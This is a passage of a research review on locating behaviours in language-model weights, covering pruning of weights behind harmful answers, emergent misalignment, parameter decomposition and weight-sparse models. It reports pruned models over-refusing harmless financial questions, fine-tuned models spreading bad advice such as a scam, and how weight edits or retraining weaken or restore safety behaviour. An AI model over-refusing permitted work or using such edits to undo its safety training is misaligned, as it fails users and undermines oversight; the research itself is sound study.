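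Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on about 400 ordinary instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign, to protect any weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks. They then set to zero the top-scoring share q of weights for harmful answers, except any that were also in the top share p for ordinary tasks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. They call the method behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning (B-TAP). *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) had used a similar contrast to find the weights behind safe behaviour, about 3% of those in Llama-2-chat.

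The researchers chose p and q by trying several settings on separate harmful requests. Of the settings that brought the harmfulness score below 0.1, they took the one with the highest accuracy on TriviaQA, the test of factual recall.

### What the models lost

B-TAP removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The table shows results for two of the three main models. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model answers willingly and specifically.

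| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Factual recall (TriviaQA) | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average over other language tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

The effect was smaller in the hardest test, which used requests from a different collection. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned 32-billion-weight Qwen still scored 0.46. Removing these weights greatly weakens the ability to write harmful answers but doesn't eliminate it.

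The control removed random weights of matching magnitude, taking the same number from each weight matrix. In three draws, neither harmfulness nor ordinary ability changed noticeably. Removing the targeted weights, by contrast, lowered scores on ordinary tests by four or five points, so those weights must contribute something to ordinary ability. The random weights aren't necessarily dead, because a model can lose 0.001% of its weights almost anywhere without a measurable effect.

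Another control kept the top-ranked weights and removed the same number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmfulness, though by less, and in Llama it damaged instruction following more. So no sharp boundary separates the weights that support harmful answers from the rest.

These few weights are spread across many layers. In Llama, removing only those in the best run of 16 consecutive layers, half the model, worked as well as removing them all. Removing those in the best run of eight had almost no effect. In the two Qwen models, even removing those in half the layers wasn't enough.

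### Factual knowledge could not be separated

To check whether B-TAP can separate any ability from the rest of a model, Orgad and colleagues also applied it to factual knowledge, scoring the weights on the models' answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They measured factual accuracy and harmfulness across a range of values for p and q. In all three models, harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. When they targeted harmful answers instead, harmfulness fell steeply with little loss of factual accuracy.

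Removing the harmful-answer weights hurts mainly harmful answers, whereas removing the weights for facts hurts both facts and harmful answers. This suggests that a model writing a harmful answer uses many of the weights it needs for any informative answer, plus a few more. It also fits the researchers' statement that the weights they found are necessary but not sufficient.

The harmfulness measure makes the control less conclusive, though. An answer must contain specific, relevant information to score highly, so a model that has forgotten facts will score lower even if the weights that make it comply are intact. Facts may also be easier to separate from some other skill, since the curvature edit by Merullo and colleagues harmed factual recall much more than some kinds of logic. Still, the control shows that protecting ordinary weights doesn't automatically produce a clean separation, which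 is the main reason to take the result for harmful answers seriously.

### One set of weights for several kinds of harm

To find out whether each kind of harm has its own weights, the researchers scored the weights on one category at a time and tested the pruned model on another. They first removed any example that belonged to both categories, so for a test on privacy violations, the malware examples excluded malware that steals personal data. Pruning the weights found from any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For example, pruning those found from malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

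The researchers also measured, in each layer, the IoU between the sets of weights that B-TAP removed for different categories. In all three models, it was substantial for pairs of harmful categories, such as malware and physical harm, and near zero between a harmful category and TriviaQA.

The paper's earlier title was *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The revised title replaces "unified" with "shared across harm types", which fits the evidence better because harm types can share some important weights and still have others of their own.

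### How protecting ordinary weights lowers the overlap

The near-zero overlap with TriviaQA is partly a result of the method. B-TAP excludes weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and harmful answers and trivia are most likely to share those weights.

Suppose the top 100 weights for harmful answers and the top 100 for trivia have 60 in common, an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43. Ordinary instructions also depend on 55 of those 60, and on five other weights in each list. Removing these 60 weights from each list leaves 40, with five in common, so the IoU falls to 5/75, or 0.07, even though the model hasn't changed.

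The settings for Llama suggest that this effect is large. The list of harmful-answer weights started with 0.004% of the weights, yet B-TAP removed at most about 0.001%. If both percentages count weights in roughly the same way, at least about three quarters of the list also ranked high for ordinary tasks, compared with the 0.07% expected by chance. Before the exclusion, then, most of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers also mattered for ordinary ones. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen, q was 0.001%, so the exclusion removed at most about half the list.

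The choice of p and q also favours separation, because the researchers selected them partly for high accuracy on TriviaQA, the same test used for the comparison.

Even a very low IoU can be well above chance for sets this small. Two random sets, each containing 0.001% of the weights, would have an IoU of about 0.000005. Orgad and colleagues also found sets of weights for refusing harmful requests, recognising them and explaining why they are harmful. They describe these sets as largely disjoint because every IoU was below 0.033, but an IoU of 0.03 would still be thousands of times the chance value.

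If the researchers protected ordinary weights in every set, exclusion alone can't explain why harmful categories overlap more with one another than with trivia. But besides being harmful, the answers in those categories come from one collection of requests and tend to be long, while trivia answers are usually a few words. A better comparison would use long, harmless answers and report the IoU before and after the exclusion.

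Other versions of the method have a similar problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses almost the same procedure to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Here too, p controls how many weights to protect, and a larger p will tend to lower the overlap with ordinary tasks. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) scores weights by their contrast between two kinds of text instead of excluding some outright. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but favouring weights with a strong contrast will still tend to produce sets with little overlap.

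The removal results are less open to this objection. They show that removing a small set of weights can weaken one behaviour much more than others, which is true even though the set was chosen for that effect. But this doesn't establish that harmful answers as a whole depend on separate weights.

### Refusing harmless requests

The pruned models refused more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers wrote harmless questions about financial advice, a subject on which models also learn to refuse some requests. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14-billion-weight Qwen refused only 1.4% of them but apologised before answering in 73.0% of cases, which it had never done before pruning. The standard tests had given little sign of this, so they are weak evidence that the removed weights had no ordinary use.

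The researchers also asked the models to explain why a request was harmful without carrying it out. After pruning, Llama refused every time and Qwen 99% of the time, compared with 50% and 1% before. On a measure that refusals couldn't affect, the average quality of the explanations fell from 4.6 to 4.2 out of 5 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it also called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that writing harmful answers is distinct from understanding harm. Much of the understanding survives, but these losses are larger than the word "distinct" suggests.

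More training can restore much of the lost ability. After the researchers briefly trained the pruned models on harmful examples, harmfulness scores rose again, though a second language model judged the answers less useful to a malicious user than those of an unpruned model given the same training. The pruned models had evidently kept much of the relevant knowledge and could be trained to use it in another way. The removed weights are therefore necessary in the model as it stands, but a different model could have the ability without them.

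### Separation grows during training

The weights behind harmful answers are easier to separate from the rest in models that have had alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. For each model, Orgad and colleagues looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered the model's TriviaQA score by no more than a fixed number of points. With a limit of five points, they could reduce harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but by 47.5% in the version that had only been pretrained.

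OLMo-3-7B allows a closer look because its developers released copies from successive stages of training. The table uses a limit of ten points. Its last column shows results from a test that measures the ability to write harmful answers separately from the tendency to refuse. The researchers ran this test only on the last three stages.

| Stage just completed | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction apart from refusal |
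|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | |
| Further training on selected text | 54.7% | |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After the model was fine-tuned on example answers, removing the weights mostly made it refuse more. Removing them also eliminated most of the underlying ability, but only after the model was trained on preferred and rejected answers. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, resembled the earlier stage, with a 39.7% reduction that was not due to refusal.

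These percentages are probably higher than they would be on new requests, because each is the best result from several settings and the requests came from the same collection as the examples used to score the weights. The stages differ in both the amount and the kind of training, so the comparison can't show that learning from preferences caused the change. The pretrained Qwen models are a partial exception, since their harmful-answer weights were already easy to separate. But these models refused 40% to 48% of the requests, which suggests that their pretraining text included examples of refusal.

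The results also varied with size among the aligned Qwen models. The researchers could not separate the weights behind harmful answers in the 1.5-billion-weight version, could do so only with a significant trade-off in the seven-billion one, and did best in the two largest. Whether a behaviour has its own weights can therefore depend on the model's size and training, as well as on the behaviour.

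### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on reckless advice about extreme sports, one model suggested a scam with fake reviews when asked about making money.

Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to find weights that support bad advice in medicine, finance or extreme sports. They removed these weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on bad advice. The pruned models learned to give bad advice on the training subject just as well as unpruned ones, but misbehaved less on other subjects. In most cases, removing weights found using one subject also limited the spread of misbehaviour after training on another. Removing random weights of matched magnitude had no such effect.

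Removing the weights for harmful answers instead reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. The two behaviours thus seem to depend on partly different weights, although most people would call both harmful. Removing weights sometimes reduced ordinary ability as well. The 14-billion-weight Qwen became significantly worse at coding without the weights found from extreme-sports advice.

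## Splitting a whole language model's weights into parts used on different inputs

Orgad and colleagues removed individual weights, so they could separate two behaviours only where those behaviours depend on different weights. If two behaviours use all the same weights in different combinations, removing individual weights cannot separate them, even if the model computes each behaviour independently. Parameter decomposition looks for these combinations by rewriting each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, or parts.

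In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model in this way, then asked which parts the model needs for each token.

### Two behaviours in the same four weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and the four weights in the second column of the table. The other columns divide each weight between two parts.

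| Connection | Weight | Sum part | Difference part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input to first output | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second input to first output | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| First input to second output | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Second input to second output | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The sum part adds the inputs and sends the total to both outputs. The difference part sends half the difference between the inputs to the first output and the negative of that to the second. The input (1, 1) gives the output (2, 2), which comes entirely from the sum part because the difference is zero. The input (1, −1) gives (1, −1), which comes entirely from the difference part.

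Pruning the two small weights damages both behaviours. The outputs become (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), so the first is 25% too small and the second is 50% too large. Removing any other weight would also change both outputs, so each behaviour needs all four weights and their masks would be identical, with an IoU of 1. Yet subtracting the difference part from the matrix removes the second behaviour and leaves the first intact. Two separate mechanisms can therefore share every weight, just as two tasks can share every neuron in the example from Saha and colleagues.

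Both parts are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix measures how much of one fixed pattern its input contains, then outputs another fixed pattern multiplied by that amount. The first pattern is the direction it reads and the second is the direction it writes. A matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, but two lists of 768 numbers specify a rank-one part of it.

A matrix can contain more mechanisms than it has rows or columns. In a plane, only two directions can be perpendicular, but three can point 120 degrees apart. A part that responds to one of these three also responds to the other two, at −0.5 times the strength. With 768 inputs, far more than 768 directions can be nearly perpendicular, so the interference is much weaker. Researchers call this superposition, and a network can tolerate the interference if few of the mechanisms are active at once. The curvature method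 of Merullo and colleagues uses perpendicular patterns, so it can't give each of these mechanisms its own direction. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.

### Learning the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. The model has 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They then kept the weights fixed and split 24 matrices into parts. There are endless ways to split a matrix, so they looked for a split where each token needs only a few of the parts.

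A second network, the predictor, gives every part an importance between 0 and 1 at each token. A part with importance 1 must stay, while removing a part with importance 0, wholly or partly, should leave the model's predictions unchanged. These importances change from token to token, whereas Csordás and colleagues learned one mask for a whole task.

Training updates the parts and the predictor together. At each step, the program multiplies every part by a number between its importance and 1, then compares the resulting predictions with the original model's. A part with an importance of 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1. The training loss has five terms.

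| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Changed predictions when the multipliers are random |
| Adversarial removal | Changed predictions under the most damaging multipliers a search can find |
| Few parts per token | The total importance of all parts at each token |
| Few tokens per part | Parts that many tokens need |
| Complete sum | Any difference between the original matrix and the sum of its parts |

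The two removal terms test many combinations because removing all the unneeded parts at once can miss parts whose effects cancel. If two parts add 3 and −3 to the same signal, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one shifts the signal by 3, so both must count as needed.

Testing combinations also rules out a useless kind of decomposition, with one part for every training text, built to give the right answer for that text and marked as needed only there. With all the other parts off, the predictions would be perfect, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the model works. Turning on a random selection of the other parts would ruin the predictions, so the removal terms penalise this decomposition.

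The fourth term discourages one part from combining unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms read different directions but write the same one, their sum is still a rank-one matrix, so one part could hold both. Suppose each is fully needed at 500 tokens, with no overlap. The total importance is 1,000 whether they form one part or two. The fourth term multiplies each part's total by roughly the base-2 logarithm of that total, which gives about 9,970 for the combined part and 8,970 in total for two separate ones, so training favours splitting them.

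The predictor's dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it analyses. Unlike the model, it also receives the tokens after the current one, so its choice of parts could in principle carry information about the next token.

### How many parts each token needs

The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. The average token needed 205 parts, or 2.1% of those alive. That is about nine per matrix, whereas fully describing one of these matrices can take 768 rank-one parts.

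The other 28,940 parts are spare slots in the decomposition, and the researchers chose the number of slots, so these parts shouldn't be read as dead weight. Each alive part can involve every weight in its matrix, so these counts don't identify any weight that the model could lose.

The number of alive parts doesn't seem to depend on the number of slots. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the process with half to four times as many slots, 6,500 to 7,000 parts were alive each time, under a slightly different definition of "alive". When they trained transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's MLPs, the number of active units instead rose roughly in proportion to the number available. The steady count is evidence that the parts reflect something about the model, though it doesn't show that another search would find the same ones.

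Some parts are needed far more often than others. In the second layer, one part that helps decide where to attend was needed at 96.7% of tokens and another at 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once. Removing the first greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Another part in the same layer was needed mainly on the word "it". A circuit made of whole heads would not show this organisation, because the heads share some of these parts and each head contains pieces of many.

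The model therefore resembles the earlier example of 20 sparse tasks that together use most of a network. It needs a small share of its parts to process each token, but thousands of them across ordinary text.

### Circuits for pronouns and brackets

To trace a single prediction, the researchers kept the parts fixed and learned new importance values for them on one prompt. The remaining parts had to preserve only the probability of one chosen token, again under random and adversarial removals.

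After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The circuit for this prediction has 150 parts. In its strongest pathway, attention in the last layer carries the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost". Removing the final part of that pathway from the full model changes the top prediction to "his". The next strongest pathway responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

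The circuit for "his" after "The prince lost" has 160 parts. It shares 95 of these, at the same positions in the sentence, with the 150-part princess circuit, which gives an intersection over union (IoU) of 95/215, or 0.44. Both circuits contain the parts that respond to the verb, but the prince circuit lacks the pathway for a female subject. Bushnaq and colleagues used a weaker penalty on the number of parts for the prince sentence, which may explain some of the difference between the circuits.

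The other circuit predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v", which the model gives a probability of 0.547. The circuit has 158 parts, most of which seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. Two MLP parts directly raise the probability of the correct bracket. Removing one from the full model lowers the probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other closing marks, so these parts seem to determine which kind of bracket it predicts.

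The pronoun and bracket circuits share at least one part, in the last layer's key matrix, which helps determine where attention goes. Almost every token needs this part. It helps move information from "princess" to "lost" in the pronoun circuit and from "u" to "v" in the bracket circuit. The part that carries the female attribute is not among the last-layer attention parts listed for the bracket circuit. This is consistent with partial overlap, where circuits share a general mechanism for moving information but use more specialised parts for the information itself. One shared part is not enough to show how large the overlap is.

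### Six parts that are sufficient but incomplete

The pronoun circuit became much smaller when the researchers stopped using random and adversarial removals. It then needed only six parts to predict "her". With all other parts turned off, these six gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

Parts outside the six also contribute usefully to this prediction. When an adversarial search chose how strongly to turn the parts outside each circuit back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 with the six-part circuit but only to 0.443 with the 150-part circuit. The full model contains pathways that raise the probability of other words, and the larger circuit includes parts that suppress those pathways. These parts aren't needed when everything outside the six is off, because the competing pathways are off too.

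The bracket circuit shows how this can make a removal test misleading. Removing the second layer's attention output parts from the full model at the token "v" reduced the probability of the right bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same parts from the circuit, with everything outside the circuit already off, left the probability at nearly 1. The second test would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't depend on these parts. So a subnetwork may lack both alternatives to a part and the competing signals that make the part necessary.

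Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the research on subnetworks has this problem, because it looks for the smallest set of weights that works when all the others are turned off. Their objection applies most strongly to using a subnetwork's size to measure how much of the model a task involves. It doesn't undermine the finding that the subnetwork is sufficient for the task, and it applies less strongly to Csordás and colleagues or Lepori and colleagues, who also removed the weights they had found from the full network.

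### What it means for a part to be unneeded

If the unneeded parts did nothing, removing them would not change the model's loss. The table shows how removing them affected the loss on new text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched that of the model with these parts removed.

| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
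|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is small compared with the total drop during training, but it cancels the gain from the last 88% of training compute, because loss falls slowly late in training. Perplexity rises from about 15 to 19. The parts that the predictor marks as unneeded therefore still improve the model's predictions together, even on ordinary text.

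Removing the unneeded parts selectively can do far more damage. The adversarial search starts from some setting of these parts and repeatedly adjusts it to push the predictions further from the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the distance with KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
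| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are much worse than uninformed guesses. The search had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch, so the result isn't just due to a quirk of one text.

Some sensitivity of this kind is unavoidable if mechanisms are in superposition. Suppose 100 inactive parts each interfere slightly with a signal, half adding 0.01 and half subtracting 0.01. Removing all 100 leaves the signal unchanged, but removing only the 50 that subtract raises it by 0.5. An adversarial search can find such a combination even when each part contributes very little. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore don't want complete robustness, although they think their decomposition should be more robust than it is. They suggest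 judging it by removals that someone might want to make, such as removing every part needed only for biology texts.

Redundancy is another reason not to equate "unneeded" with "unused". If either of two parts can do the same job, as in an OR gate, the training loss allows the predictor to mark one as needed and the other as unneeded, even if the model uses both.

An importance of 0 is best read as a prediction that the model doesn't need a part at one token, under most combinations of removals. This is a much weaker claim than calling the part dead weight, because it may be essential at the next token.

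The researchers also made one permanent change to the weights. They chose a part needed almost only after the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples made the same change with smaller side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning did less damage to the surrounding text but more to text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this case because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so it doesn't show that other behaviours would be as easy to change.

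### Decomposing larger models

This method is hard to use on larger models mainly because each part has to be trained using changes in the final predictions, and in a deep model many layers separate a matrix from those predictions. Two later methods train the parts using the matrix's own output instead, but drop some of the requirements that connect the parts to the original weights.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) ties each part to a feature of the model's internal signals. A small network learns to represent those signals with a few active features at a time, and each part is on only when its feature is active. Together, the parts that are on must reproduce the weight matrix's output. On average, 32 parts are on at each token.

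They compared this method with that of Bushnaq and colleagues on one matrix in each of three models. In the first test, a language model was given four passages on which one part was active and a fifth on which a different part was active, and had to pick out the fifth. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the second test, they removed the parts with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature of the output, measured how much that feature changed relative to the others, and divided the result by the same figure for randomly chosen parts.

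| Test | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, Cao and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Odd one out, Bushnaq and colleagues | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Removal compared with random, Cao and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Removal compared with random, Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When they targeted several features of Qwen at once, the removal figure reached 11.1, compared with 0.8 for the older method. The effects still spread well beyond their targets. In the single-feature test on Qwen, the change in the chosen feature was only 0.053 times the change in the others, though this ratio was 6.7 times the random result.

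The new parts are clearly easier to interpret and to target in these models. But Cao and colleagues' method, unlike the earlier one, doesn't require the parts to add up to the original matrix or the inactive parts to be removable in any combination. An inactive part in their decomposition is therefore weaker evidence that the model can do without it than an unneeded part in the earlier one. When they added these requirements to a related method, its results generally got worse. The comparison may also disadvantage the earlier method, which Bushnaq and colleagues developed for decomposing all the matrices of a small model together.

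The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed in full was GPT-2 small. They split its 72 matrices into 442,368 parts and looked for a well-known circuit that identifies which of two people received something. Several parts matched the known roles of the circuit's attention heads. One of these heads helps rule out the name mentioned twice. Removing one query part and one key part from its weights largely suppressed its usual attention pattern, which is direct evidence that those two parts are necessary for the pattern.

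Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had taken a different approach in August, in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate each matrix as the product of two mostly zero matrices. Each resulting part reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. No predictor selects parts for each token, so all of them stay on until a researcher removes some.

A part with few connections isn't necessarily needed on few inputs. The matrix in the two-by-two example also splits into one part that uses only the first input coordinate and another that uses only the second. Specifying these parts takes six nonzero numbers, compared with eight for the sum and difference parts. But both behaviours need both of the new parts, so this simpler split doesn't show that the behaviours are separable.

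The method's advantage is that it needs very little data. For one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, it came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the competing methods needed about a million. Yan and colleagues also applied it to one matrix in each of several Qwen2.5 models and in Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in any of these studies. They ranked the parts by their estimated effect on a task, then measured how well the model performed the task when they kept only the top parts and how much worse it did when they removed them. To reach a given result, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from competing methods. Counting connections favours parts designed to have few of them, but they report that their circuits usually contained fewer parts too.

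The errors accumulate when the method replaces every matrix in a model. Yan and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero weights, about 68% fewer than in the original matrices. The loss was 3.90, and fine-tuning the remaining weights on 16.4 million tokens reduced it to 3.44. A comparable model trained to be sparse from the start reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens. As with pruned models, fine-tuning may have moved some functions into different weights, so the fine-tuned model's circuits may not match the original GPT-2's.

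## Models trained with almost all weights at zero

Methods that split a trained model's matrices into parts try to separate behaviours that training has already mixed together. Another approach limits the mixing during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

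### Training with a fixed number of weights

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained to predict Python code. After every training step, the program keeps only the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of the run. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the program still updates it and keeps the new value if it is large enough. Magnitude pruning applies the same rule to a model that has finished training, whereas these models can adapt to the zeros during the rest of training.

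A separate dense table supplies bigram predictions, so the sparse weights don't have to store them. Without the table, many tasks would share the weights that store these predictions.

Among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights made worse predictions but had smaller circuits. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights improved predictions and made circuits smaller. Most of the added positions end up at zero, but they allow the nonzero weights to be arranged in more ways during training.

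Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

### Cutting out a circuit for each task

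The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they trained a mask, much as Csordás and colleagues did, but with one entry for each node instead of each weight. A node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers passed between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. They fixed each removed node at its average value over the training text, and searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right answer.

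The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, but this task uses only nine. The other 32, if they have any use, are presumably used for other text.

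Circuits in a sparse model were on average about 16 times smaller across the tasks than circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Some of this difference may arise because circuit size was measured in edges, although only nodes were removed. If 20 nodes feed into 20 others in a dense layer, all 400 weights between them count, even if the task needs only a few. But Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller than on the other tasks.

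Small circuits aren't necessarily separate, though, and the size comparison doesn't measure how far those for different tasks overlap.

### Whether the model needs the circuit

To test whether the circuit was necessary, Gao and colleagues removed only its nodes. The model then did much worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. They measured performance only on the circuit's own task, so the test doesn't show whether other tasks depend on different weights.

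The result may depend on how sparse the model is. Yan and colleagues trained their own sparse version of GPT-2 small, with about 68% of the weights at zero. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it. Nearly a third of the weights were still nonzero, so the model may have had other ways to do these tasks that the circuit left out.

Even the much sparser models contain some duplication. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, attention in two successive layers writes nearly the same signal to one channel. Deleting the second layer's contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004, but replacing it with a simple function of the first layer's raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer adds little information, but its contribution still seems necessary to strengthen the signal.

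Drori found a more serious problem with the circuits themselves. Pruning can assemble a circuit for something the model presumably never learned to do. As a check, Drori searched for a circuit that would follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", which makes no sense in the sentences used. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

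A circuit can also perform a real task differently from the full model. In one test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 searches with different random seeds, 77 produced an accurate circuit, but many of these failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right.

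Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method and doesn't take them as evidence against sparse training. The experiments set removed nodes to zero. This gave smaller circuits than setting the nodes to average values, but may have made the circuits less faithful to the model.

### Writing a rule for each weight

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time from the full model, instead of searching for circuits, to see where in ordinary text each weight mattered.

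Researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. They set each weight to zero in turn, ran the model on a sample of text and measured how much its prediction changed at every token. For each weight, they then gave another language model the passages around the most affected tokens, using enough tokens to cover 90% of the total change. This second model wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python program that checks a token and its neighbours.

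To score a rule, the researchers tested the effect of keeping the weight only where the rule was true, and of keeping it only where the rule was false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004. If keeping it only where the rule is true reduces that rise to 0.00004, this recovers 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the rule is false reduces the rise to 0.00032, this recovers 20%. The score is the lower of 90% and 80% (100% minus the 20%), so this rule scores 80%.

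A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 75% and is true for no more than half the tokens. The second condition excludes a rule that is always true, which would score 100%. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed with a rule that was true only at the words "import" and "from".

A rule might fit one sample of text by luck, so the researchers tested the best rule for each weight on new text. A weight counts towards the robust rate only if its average score over ten new samples was reliably high.

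| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. On the original text, the sparse model's rate was 1.6 times the dense model's, but its robust rate was more than six times the dense model's robust rate. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reported 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results on one new sample.

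A weight without a robust rule may still have a clear purpose. The rules can check nearby tokens, but they can't easily express, for example, that a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when the rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the eight tokens before it. Pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model looked for the rules, and stronger models found more of them. So although 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model failed the robust test, this is not evidence that they are dead weight.

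The rules can also separate functions that share a neuron. One neuron in that model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. This fits Csordás and colleagues' argument that functions can share a unit while using different weights.

### Effects too small to measure

Removing a single weight changed the average loss by anywhere from less than 0.000001 to more than 0.001. Gao and colleagues' model had a loss of 2.34 on the Python code in this study, so a change of 0.001 is about 0.04% of the total. These figures give the size of each change but not its direction, so some removals may have improved the predictions.

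The sparse models had many weights with an effect of at least 0.0001, and about a quarter of those had robust rules. Drori's dense model had few such weights, and the sample from Pythia had none. (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also give the full range for all four models, which is inconsistent with the result for Pythia.) The dense models probably had fewer because they spread each function over many more weights.

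When an effect is below 0.000001, numerical error can be as large as the effect. A dead weight would have an effect this small, but a useful one could too. If a weight matters at only one token in two million, and removing it raises the loss there by 1, the average loss rises by only 0.0000005. A weight could also help some predictions and harm others by the same amount, or have a backup that takes over when it is removed.

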